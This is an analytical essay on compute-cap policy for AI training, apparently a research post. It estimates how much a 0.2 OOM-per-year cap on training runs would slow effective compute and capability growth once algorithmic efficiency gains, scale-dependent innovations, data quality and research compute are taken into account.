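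The shares also depend on how fast training compute would grow without a cap. Epoch AI's interval for that growth is 4-fold to 6-fold a year, and the 58% becomes 63% at 4-fold and 54% at 6-fold. Future growth could also be slower than past growth. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while if developers give training runs a larger share of the chips or run them for longer, but not forever. If uncapped runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, the cap would leave 77% of the growth at a = 3 and would hardly be worth enforcing. Epoch AI expects the current trends to last through 2030, so fivefold is still a reasonable baseline for the next few years.

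### When the schedule would have allowed GPT-4

GPT-4's estimated training compute is 1.447 OOM above what the 0.2 OOM schedule allows on 1 January 2022. The limit rises by 0.2 OOM a year, so it reaches GPT-4's level after 7.2 years, in March 2029, the date given in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*.

Now count in effective FLOP, with the recipe of January 2022 as the reference, and let efficiency triple each year. Effective compute at the limit rises by 0.677 OOM a year, so the wait is

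1.447 ÷ 0.677 ≈ 2.1 years

and ends in February 2024. At that point the schedule allows 2.7 × 10²⁴ physical FLOP, about a tenth of what GPT-4 took, and the recipe is about ten times as efficient as the reference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* does the same kind of sum in chips: at threefold a year, a run that needed 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia data-centre chip) in 2022 needs only about 1,000 in 2024. Counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023, six years of waiting turn into eleven months.

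The calculation assumes OpenAI trained GPT-4 with the reference recipe, but the real recipe was presumably somewhat better. If it was as good as the threefold trend implies for the release date, GPT-4's effective compute was 3.7 times higher than assumed and the wait ends in December 2024, still more than four years before the official date.

The choice of *a* matters more. GPT-4's abilities are no longer new, but if everyone had followed the schedule, nobody would have had a GPT-4 to distil or imitate. The slower frontier rate therefore applies, not the catch-up rates of 16-fold and 60-fold in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The wait ends in August 2025 if *a* is 1.58, in June 2023 if it is 6, and in mid-March 2023 if it is 10. OpenAI released the real GPT-4 that same week in March, so at tenfold the cap would have delayed nothing. That last result is implausible,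 because the tenfold guess is about recent progress and includes reasoning models, which arrived only in late 2024.

A training run of GPT-4's size would still become legal in March 2029, but it would produce a very different model. After seven years of threefold annual gains, training methods would be about 2,800 times as efficient as in 2022, giving the run an effective compute of 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

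### From effective compute to capability

Effective compute is only a means to an end, and a 2,400-fold rise in it sounds more alarming than it is, because each further unit of capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. With the average return to compute and the yearly gain from better recipes that Ho and colleagues estimated from benchmark scores,

capability gain per year = 0.168 × ln g + 0.297

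The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their scale is 1.05, which gives the results a more familiar unit.

| Physical compute | Gain from more compute | Gain from better recipes | Total per year | Time for a gain as large as GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend (g = 5) | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 1.9 years |
| Cap of 0.2 OOM (g = 1.58) | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 2.8 years |
| Frozen (g = 1) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.5 years |

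The cap slows progress by about a third, and freezing compute altogether slows it by a little under half. Moving from a cap that allows slow growth to a freeze would therefore take extra political effort for a fairly small additional slowdown.

The share left under the cap, 66%, necessarily matches the earlier table's row for a = 6, because capability in the equation is linear in the logarithm of effective compute, and 0.297 a year corresponds to roughly sixfold growth.

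Ho and colleagues offer another translation. They relate their capability score to a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model can complete it at a given success rate:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

By this formula, the time horizon doubles every four months if compute grows on trend, every six months under the cap, and every seven and a half months if compute is frozen. The formula fits existing models well, explaining 85% of the variation, but those models improved through larger training runs and better training recipes at the same time. Nobody knows whether it would hold if only the recipes improved.

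The 0.57 in the first row is close to the observed 0.55 a year, but that proves little, because the 0.297 is roughly what remained of the observed trend after subtracting the effect of compute. Each year the cap removes k × ln(5 ÷ 1.58), or k × 1.15, of capability, where k is the return to compute. The cap slows progress by 23% with the values from the Llama 3.1 family, where k is 0.12, and by 40% with those from Llama 2, where k is 0.20.

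The effect could be larger. If ten times the compute adds 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, as in the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, the cap would remove about 7.5 of the 14 points that the best models gain each year. But better recipes would then contribute only about 3.5 points a year, equivalent to a 1.7-fold efficiency gain, which seems too low for recent models. Epoch AI observed in an early 2026 essay on software progress that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which would be hard to explain with such small recipe gains. A third is a sensible central estimate for the share of yearly progress lost to the cap, and anything between a quarter and a half is defensible.

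All these versions assume that better training methods help small runs as much as large ones, which Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test. If large runs gain more, the cap would slow progress more than the table suggests.

### An allowance that shrinks

A regulator who wants to limit effective compute has to run the formula backwards. If effective compute may grow by a factor h each year, the physical allowance must change by

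g = h ÷ a

If efficiency triples every year, the regulator must cut the allowance to a third of its previous value each year to hold effective compute constant (h = 1). To let effective compute grow by 0.2 OOM a year, a factor of 1.58, it must multiply the allowance by 1.58 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.53 each year, a cut of 47%.

This is arguably what *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* asks for. Its proposed measure multiplies a model's FLOP by the saving from any "major" algorithmic innovation, and a regulator who applied that to every gain, large or small, would be capping effective compute. The year-by-year limits would then be limits on effective compute, and the physical allowance would go down instead of up. From the same starting point, with a at 3, the possibilities look like this (all in FLOP):

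| Year | Physical limit, growing 0.2 OOM a year | Effective compute at that limit | Physical limit if effective compute may grow 0.2 OOM a year | Physical limit if effective compute must stay level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| 2024 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 2026 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 5.1 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²² | 1.2 × 10²² |
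| 2028 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁸ | 2.2 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| 2030 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁹ | 6.1 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |

By 2030, one reading of the schedule permits training runs more than 6,000 times larger than the other does. The strictest limit for that year, 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is about enough to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. A single H100 could do that in under a week, so a regulator can't find violations on that scale by looking for large data centres.

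A limit meant to keep out a dangerous model would start much higher and take longer to fall to 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, though perhaps not much longer. Suppose it starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the largest known run. The catch-up rates apply here because models of that size exist and others can learn from them. If efficiency triples each year, the limit has to fall to 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP within about 14 years. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the limit reaches that level in six and a half years, and at sixtyfold in under four. *The Closing Window* argues that governing AI through compute probably stops working once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. It concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would likely need some restrictions on research as well.

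A shrinking allowance also requires the regulator to estimate a, the yearly efficiency gain, correctly, because any error changes the growth of effective compute by the same factor. If the regulator assumes threefold gains and cuts the allowance by 47% a year, but the true rate is sixfold, effective compute grows 3.2-fold a year instead of 1.58-fold. That is 0.5 OOM a year, the same rate of growth in training runs that the 0.2 OOM target was meant to slow. If the true rate is 1.58-fold, the same cut shrinks effective compute by 17% a year, which is far stricter than intended. Both errors are easy to make with the present evidence on a.

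### A bound needs a ceiling on the multiplier

Stripped of any assumption about steady growth, the relation between the cap and effective compute is an inequality. At any date t, the largest permitted run satisfies

E(t) ≤ C_max(t) × A(t)

The cap fixes C_max(t), but we can calculate a limit on effective compute at a given date only if we also know how large A(t) could be by then. If A(t) has no ceiling, no cap above zero limits effective compute.

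The estimates of a are averages over past years, so none of them supplies such a ceiling. Compounded for five years under the 0.2 OOM cap, the 2-fold to 50-fold interval around Epoch AI's best guess gives growth of 320-fold to about 3 billion-fold, and there is a one-in-five chance that the true rate is outside that interval. A does not have to rise smoothly either. A single discovery that cut the compute for a given result tenfold would equal five years of compute growth under the cap, and developers could use it in their next run.

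The multiplier can't grow forever, since no recipe trains a model with zero operations. But this limit helps only if it's near, and the little evidence available suggests it isn't. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* examines a public contest to train a model about the size of GPT-2 to a fixed error as fast as possible. It predicts that improvements in the contest will eventually run out, but that efficiency could rise by several more orders of magnitude first, especially if contestants could change the architecture more freely. If efficiency peaked at a thousand times today's level, a run at today's compute limit could still match one that now takes a thousand times the compute.

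If the cap doesn't change the efficiency multiplier a, then after five years the largest permitted run has about 1/310 of the effective compute it would have had under the fivefold trend, whether a is 2 or 50.

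## What the gains consist of, and which need larger training runs

Gundlach and colleagues rebuilt old pre-training recipes and ran them alongside modern ones to test whether the gains depend on run size. They replace the single multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain (CEG), with a function f(C). If the old recipe needs compute C to reach some error, the new one needs C ÷ f(C). An innovation is scale-independent if f is the same at every C and scale-dependent if f rises with C. Part of the benefit of a scale-dependent innovation comes only with larger runs, so a growth cap delays that part and a freeze prevents it.

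### Most changes save little in a small model

In an ablation experiment, researchers take a modern recipe, put one old component back and measure how much more compute the model then needs. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models. Theirs had only 3.6 million parameters. Rescaling the numbers inside the network before each layer's calculation instead of after it made the biggest difference, reducing the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, a newer way of encoding word order by 1.44 and a newer activation function by 1.17. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed it by less than 5%.

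If these savings were independent, they would multiply with one another and with the gain from switching from LSTMs to Transformers, making the modern recipe 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM. When the researchers compared the two directly, the modern recipe was 7.9 times as efficient. Their explanation is that the parts of a recipe suit one another, so an old part does worse in a modern network than it did in older networks, and each ablation overstates what the newer part contributed.

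Multiplying the savings that separate papers report overstates the total, because the savings overlap. The size of the overlap depends on the method of comparison. Four post-2017 changes to the Transformer should together reduce training compute by a factor of 3.55, but the measured factor is 1.33 when researchers compare fitted scaling curves and 2.7 when they compare individual training runs.

Some innovations are hard to test in such small models. Published estimates for three of them are 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these gains brings the total at this scale to about 76-fold, far short of the 22,000-fold that Epoch AI's trend implies.

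### Two changes that pay off in large runs

An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a compressed summary of what it has read. A Transformer, introduced in 2017, can look back directly at every earlier token in its window. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at many sizes, the largest having between 20 and 30 million parameters, and subtracted an error floor of 1.9. The remaining error fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. Undoing the four post-2017 changes moved the Transformer's exponent only to −0.089, so those changes reduce error but have little effect on how fast it falls as compute grows.

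With these exponents, ten times the compute removes 19% of the avoidable error from a Transformer and 14% from an LSTM. The LSTM therefore needs a larger multiple of the Transformer's compute as the target error falls. It needs 7.9 times as much to reach an avoidable error of 3.4 and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla. For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the Kaplan formula gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, while the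 Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Developers who follow the Chinchilla formula need 3.7 times less compute to reach the Kaplan model's error.

Under this formula, the two rules are equally good at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla split reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 18 at 10²⁴. Kaplan's group worked with small models, where the mistake wasted almost no compute. Nobody knows how many developers followed the Kaplan rule, so the historical saving is less certain than the calculated one.

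Gundlach and colleagues then combine the separate gains at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a typical notable model from 2023. A "Kaplan Transformer" here is an early Transformer with the Kaplan split between parameters and tokens.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Kaplan Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla split | 3.7× | 16% |
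| Scale-independent changes, including mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| All together | 3,360× | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share of the total is most fairly calculated using logarithms. By that measure, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain. The gain averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, and the total is lower than Epoch AI's 22,000-fold figure by a factor of 6.5. Better data could explain the difference, but Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, has said that they don't claim it must be the cause.

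The 352-fold gain is an extrapolation over about five orders of magnitude, since the largest LSTM runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so small errors in the exponents change the result a great deal. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% narrower or wider, with the curves held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. LSTMs have also received far less tuning at scale than Transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. Droppo and Elibol found a similar difference between the two designs in speech models in 2021, but other researchers have reported that changing the architecture hardly affects the exponent. The claim that Transformers gain more from scale is fairly well supported, but the estimated size of their advantage in 2023 is not.

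Figures from the paper's earlier version still circulate. That version, which MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* summarises, extrapolated to 2025 instead of 2023 and estimated a gain of more than 20,000-fold. Two more years of compute growth would raise the current version's total by a factor of about 2.7, even with no new algorithms. The rest of the difference presumably comes from revised measurements.

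### Progress against an obsolete reference

Suppose a series of modern Transformers all use the same recipe, while their training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Gundlach and colleagues use for notable models. The recipe includes a mixture-of-experts design, in which the network sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The series' efficiency multiplier grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2 when measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. The multiplier against LSTMs grows without any new discovery, only because a hypothetical LSTM would fall further behind at each new size.

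To see what a cap does to the 63%, suppose the multiplier is a power of compute, C^x. Then 4.1^x = 1.63, and

x = ln 1.63 ÷ ln 4.1 ≈ 0.35

If compute grows by a factor g each year, the multiplier grows by g^0.35.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Yearly efficiency gain against LSTMs | Yearly efficiency gain against dense Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 63% | 0 |
| 1.58× (cap of 0.2 OOM) | 17% | 0 |
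| 1× (freeze) | 0 | 0 |

The exponents fitted to the experiments give an x of 0.39 if C is the Transformer's compute and 0.28 if C is the LSTM's. These values put the gain under the cap between 14% and 20%, a range that includes the 17%. All these figures depend on both curves staying straight far beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

For a developer who already trains Transformers, even the 17% is no extra progress. Under the cap, this developer's compute grows 1.58-fold in a year, which lowers the avoidable error by 4.2% at the Transformer's exponent of 0.093. Measured against an LSTM, efficiency also rises by 20% (using the value of x for Transformer compute), so effective compute grows 1.89-fold. But the LSTM's exponent is only 0.067, so 1.89 times the compute lowers its error by the same 4.2%. The efficiency gain only restates the Transformer's steeper curve in LSTM units, and adding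 it to the capability gain from a larger Transformer run counts the same improvement twice.

This could make the usual threefold rate too high for a capped developer. Epoch AI estimated that rate from models that span the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. If the estimate includes the full 63%, the part that doesn't depend on larger training runs is 3 ÷ 1.63, or about 1.8-fold a year. Measured against current Transformers, effective compute under a cap of 0.2 OOM a year would then grow 2.9-fold a year instead of 4.75-fold. The cap would leave 48% of the growth expected on the fivefold compute trend, compared with 58% if the whole threefold gain were independent of scale.

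Even the 1.8-fold rate includes the immediate, one-time gain from adopting Transformers. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calculates from the paper's earlier version that efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 along the actual path of compute, but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers.

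Forethought concludes from this that a hard limit on training runs would work better than people have assumed. Its example is a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal would also restrict algorithmic research, partly on the expectation that the compute needed for a given capability will fall threefold a year. If most of that fall depended on larger runs, restricting research would be less necessary.

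The argument is sound for the transition from LSTMs to Transformers but weaker for recent progress. The sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues compares models from 2023 to 2025, long after Transformers had replaced LSTMs. They take the return to compute from Llama models, which are Transformers, so they already attribute the Transformer's steeper curve to compute rather than to efficiency gains. Correcting for the switch from LSTMs would therefore not lower the sixfold rate, though other scale-dependent innovations could still inflate it.

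The gain from mixture-of-experts probably grows with compute, although Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant 2-fold gain. For *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage over dense models grows with compute. To test their formula for this advantage, they trained a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model reached a slightly lower error with about a seventh of the compute.

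At the sparsity they recommend, their fitted formula implies that the advantage grows by roughly a quarter with every tenfold increase in compute. The advantage therefore grows 18% a year if compute grows fivefold a year, and 5% a year under the cap. This means a dense Transformer is not a neutral reference either, and the zeros in the first two rows of the table's last column should be small positive numbers.

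A cap still allows the saving that such a design offers at the permitted size. A developer limited to 10²² FLOP who switched from a dense model to this design would get the sevenfold gain on the next run. The cap delays only the further growth in the advantage that comes with larger runs. Even under a complete freeze on training compute, a future design whose advantage grows steeply with compute could bring a large gain, provided it was already better at the frozen size.

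### Better data at a fixed budget

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. In September 2026, two researchers published a direct comparison of data and model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on combinations of them with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The text collections run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection filtered with a trained classifier. Prediction error isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so they used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice.

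At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both at once cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The combined saving would be 44-fold if the two were independent, so these savings overlap too.

Each comparison holds compute constant, which makes 1.57-fold a direct estimate of pre-training progress under a freeze, for very small models. Nothing in it depends on growing runs, so a cap would leave it alone. The estimate is well below threefold, and the experimenters give several reasons:

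- Some improvements help only in larger models or with longer texts.
- The comparison leaves out better tokenisers and methods that make a model cheaper to run.
- One recipe and one text collection may not represent the best work of their year.
- Other tests would reward other kinds of data.

For example, models trained on the Pile did much worse on these tests than models trained on OpenWebText, although the Pile is newer and more varied. This is probably because a large part of the Pile consists of scientific papers, code and legal documents, while the questions are in everyday English.

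The comparison also misses much of the purpose of recipe research, which is to make larger runs possible. As runs grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs short. Many recipe changes are meant to prevent these problems and save no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under a cap, developers would need less of this work and could work on efficiency instead.

The joint rate of 1.57-fold a year also leaves out mixture-of-experts, since OLMo 2 is a dense model. A sevenfold gain from mixture-of-experts, spread over the same six years, would add 38% a year and raise the joint rate to about 2.2-fold if the gains multiplied fully. These rates and the 1.8-fold left after correcting Epoch AI's estimate suggest that pre-training efficiency at a fixed, large budget improves roughly 1.5-fold to 2.2-fold a year. This range excludes post-training.

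Most of the datasets in the comparison are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and selecting more carefully from a fixed archive must eventually stop producing gains. Model-written text could enlarge the supply, but the experiments did not test it. A cap would ease the shortage by slowing growth in the number of tokens a run needs. If parameters and tokens grow in step, that number grows with the square root of the run's compute. It would grow 26% a year under a cap that limits compute growth to 0.2 OOM a year, compared with 2.2-fold a year if compute grows fivefold annually.

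### Savings that shrink as runs grow

Some innovations help small runs more than large ones. Data filtering appears to be one, according to Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They applied five standard filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version. With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version.

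This seems to be because a small model has to use scarce parameters on junk, whereas a large one has the capacity to keep the junk separate and still learn from whatever is useful in it. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the larger models.

For the full archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that training on unfiltered data would beat training on data from a standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP. The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. From that level, runs would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in under five years if compute grew fivefold a year, and in about 16 years if a cap limited growth to 0.2 OOM a year. A cap would therefore keep filtering useful for longer. The prediction extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and covers only dense models without post-training.

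The 12-fold data gain comes from models far too small to tolerate junk data, so the gain from filtering alone is probably smaller at the frontier. Evidence from somewhat larger runs is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues report that DCLM's makers claim a tenfold saving for their filtered text, but that most older web collections were within threefold of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP.

Optimisers show a similar pattern. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that most of the gains have come from improvements in data, but sees signs that algorithms themselves have begun to contribute more. One sign is the spread of Muon, an optimiser that competes with the standard AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimisers after carefully tuning each. The fastest, including Muon, were 1.4 times as fast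 as AdamW in models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. If the speedup keeps shrinking as models grow, these optimisers would add almost nothing at the frontier, with or without a cap.

Cunningham and colleagues say that efficiency measurements at several scales would be the best data for separating the return to better algorithms from the return to compute. Existing experiments mostly stop at 10¹⁷ to 10²² FLOP, and any realistic cap would be well above that.

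### Post-training and the progress of recent years

None of these experiments covers post-training, where much of the recent progress has come from. The most important method is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, in which the model reasons at length and training rewards the attempts that succeed. Forethought thinks this method is probably scale-dependent. A model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reward it, and small models stop improving at a lower level than large ones. But no one has measured how the gain varies with compute, and Forethought treats the question as open.

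This dependence on scale would matter less under a growth cap than the LSTM comparison suggests. Today's frontier models are already large enough for reinforcement learning to work well, so a cap that starts near the frontier would leave the method available, though a ceiling far below the frontier might rule it out. Further gains could still depend on scale beyond the minimum the method needs. The cap would then slow them, particularly since reinforcement learning itself uses compute that counts towards the training run's total.

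Many recent gains don't seem to have needed larger runs. Capabilities improved in a year when training compute hardly grew, and innovations that pay off only as runs grow can't explain that. According to Epoch AI's essay, better data is the likelier cause. The essay's definition of data includes the exercises and simulated tasks that developers build for reinforcement learning. These could keep improving under a cap, although better data might also make the scaling curve steeper, so that larger runs gain more from it.

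A developer with capped compute should therefore expect pre-training efficiency to improve less than threefold a year. The sixfold and tenfold estimates for recent models remain possible under a cap only if post-training and its data account for most of the difference, and no one has measured how much of that contribution would remain at a fixed compute budget.

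## Whether algorithmic research needs growing compute

A method that works in a small training run may still have taken a lot of compute to find, because researchers test ideas by training trial models and many ideas fail. If a cap reduced this testing, efficiency would improve more slowly. Effective compute would then grow by less than the 4.75-fold a year implied by a cap of 0.2 OOM a year and a constant threefold yearly efficiency gain. The shortfall would depend on whether the cap covers experiments as well as final runs, and on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

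### Ideas as a product of experiments

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the clearest model in which the effect is large. They measure progress with the time horizon that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses for software tasks at a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The model has two equations:

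H = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−δ) × X^λ

H is the time horizon, C the compute of the final training run, A the efficiency multiplier and X the experiment compute. F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. The second equation, a standard one in the economics of growth, describes research. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiment compute speeds up research, and δ sets how much harder each further percentage gain is to find as A rises.

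If X stops growing, A keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. A steady percentage gain needs growing experiment compute, and the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

growth rate of A = r × growth rate of X, where r = λ ÷ δ

Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of experiment compute. The time horizon then grows at

growth rate of H = s × (growth rate of C + r × growth rate of X)

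where s is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate s at about 0.45, so doubling effective compute lengthens the horizon by 37%. If developers split their compute between experiments and final runs in fixed proportions, C and X grow at the same rate, and progress is proportional to the growth of compute. Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon.

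This result requires s to stay constant as runs get larger. To check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each trained with a fixed recipe. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them. That rose to 95% after they corrected for the larger Llama models, which have too little training data for their size. The line flattens slightly at the top.

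The test supports the link from effective compute to time horizon, but it gives no evidence about the research equation, which is the part that matters for a cap. Because compute, staff numbers and time horizons have all grown roughly exponentially, the trends can't show whether more compute or more researchers produced the better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues assume it was compute because that is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple. This assumption also rules out AI systems speeding up research without more compute.

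Adding researchers to the model changes its forecast only slightly. In an appendix, researchers are a second input alongside compute, with about two-thirds of the weight, and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The cut is still large because slower compute growth directly limits the size of final training runs, regardless of its effect on research.

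Whitfill and colleagues base their forecasts on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending, which follows the past trend until about 2028 and then slows. Compared with a continuation of the 2019–2025 trend, the slowdown delays models that complete month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and models that complete them 80% of the time by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, these delays grow, with the delay for week-long tasks at 50% reliability rising from two years to seven.

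### A cap with and without the experiments

On trend, compute grows fivefold a year (0.70 OOM) and efficiency threefold (0.48 OOM), so r is about 0.68. If a cap held the growth of all compute, including compute for experiments, to 0.2 OOM a year, efficiency growth would fall to 0.68 × 0.2 ≈ 0.14 OOM, or 1.37-fold a year, and effective compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year. A time horizon that doubles every four months on trend would then double every 14 months. The formula based on benchmark scores gave six months, assuming the cap did not affect efficiency gains.

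If the cap applies only to the largest run, experiment compute can keep growing fivefold a year, and research does not slow down in the model. The table shows both cases and a version in which staff numbers keep growing 1.6-fold a year. That version uses the weights for compute and staff that Whitfill and colleagues cite for OpenAI, scaled to match the same threefold trend.

| Rule | Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute |
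|---|---|---|
| No cap | 3× | 15× |
| Cap of 0.2 OOM on final runs only | 3× | 4.75× |
| Same cap on all compute, research needs compute and staff | 1.8× | 2.9× |
| Same cap on all compute, research needs only compute | 1.4× | 2.2× |

These are long-run rates, and research would take a few years to slow down to them. If λ is 1, a value chosen only for illustration, the last row's efficiency gain is still 2.1-fold in the first year. Over five years, efficiency improves about 11-fold, compared with 4.8-fold if the long-run rate applied from the start and 243-fold if the cap did not slow research. With the same λ, a complete freeze on compute would still allow a 1.9-fold gain in the first year and a 1.14-fold gain in the fifth.

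Most proposals restrict single runs, so the second row applies to them. OpenAI's final runs accounted for only about a tenth of its research compute spending in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates from stock-exchange filings that the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

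A cap on final runs might help research by freeing chips for experiments, but the effect is small. If OpenAI had cancelled its final runs and given all their compute to experiments, experiment compute would have risen by about 11%. With r at 0.68, that would produce a one-time gain of about 7% in algorithmic efficiency. At MiniMax, the gain would be 19%.

Whether research budgets keep growing matters far more. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple its 2025 budget, though this includes the cost of serving customers. Developers who can't enlarge their final training runs might stop expanding their research clusters, or they might spend more on research because better algorithms are the main way left to get ahead. I know of no evidence that settles which they would do.

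Experiments may also have to grow along with the final run, because results from tiny models can mislead. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tests how easily researchers' work can replace compute in AI research. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but they barely substitute for each other in a second model, which accounts for experiments near the size of the largest runs needing more compute as those runs grow. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and consider it unclear whether larger training runs need larger experiments. They suggest randomly varying research teams' staff and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

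Under the second model, the need for large experiments could weaken a cap's effect on research, although it might seem to do the opposite. Suppose a useful experiment must be at least 1% of the size of the final run. On trend, the compute needed for a useful experiment and the compute available for research both grow fivefold each year, so the number of useful experiments stays the same. If a cap limits growth in both final runs and research compute to 1.58-fold a year, the number still stays the same, and research need not slow. If the cap limits only final runs to that rate, researchers can run about 3.2 times as many useful experiments each year as the year before.

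### What 36 innovations cost to develop

A more direct approach is to add up the compute behind past discoveries. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024. For each innovation, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in the original paper, including the comparison models, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The estimated total for the Transformer paper, for example, is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips.

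Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so researchers don't need to train a whole model to check them. Researchers may still need many chips at once. One method for splitting a model across machines took almost no FLOP but used hardware with about 480 times the computing speed of an H100.

About half of the innovations would fit under a cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, and about half would fit on eight H100s. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The estimate overstates a cap's effect, since researchers short of compute could run smaller experiments, abandon bad ideas sooner or let their chips run longer. Eight H100s running for a year at 40% of peak speed perform about 10²³ FLOP, enough in principle for 20 of the 27 innovations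 whose FLOP use can be measured. A cap on individual runs would also exclude fewer innovations than estimated, because Barnett's totals cover all the runs in a paper.

Caps on final runs are far above these amounts. The most compute-intensive innovation in the catalogue took 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and all 36 together took about 1.5 × 10²⁴. The 0.2 OOM schedule would permit a single run in 2026 to use four times that total.

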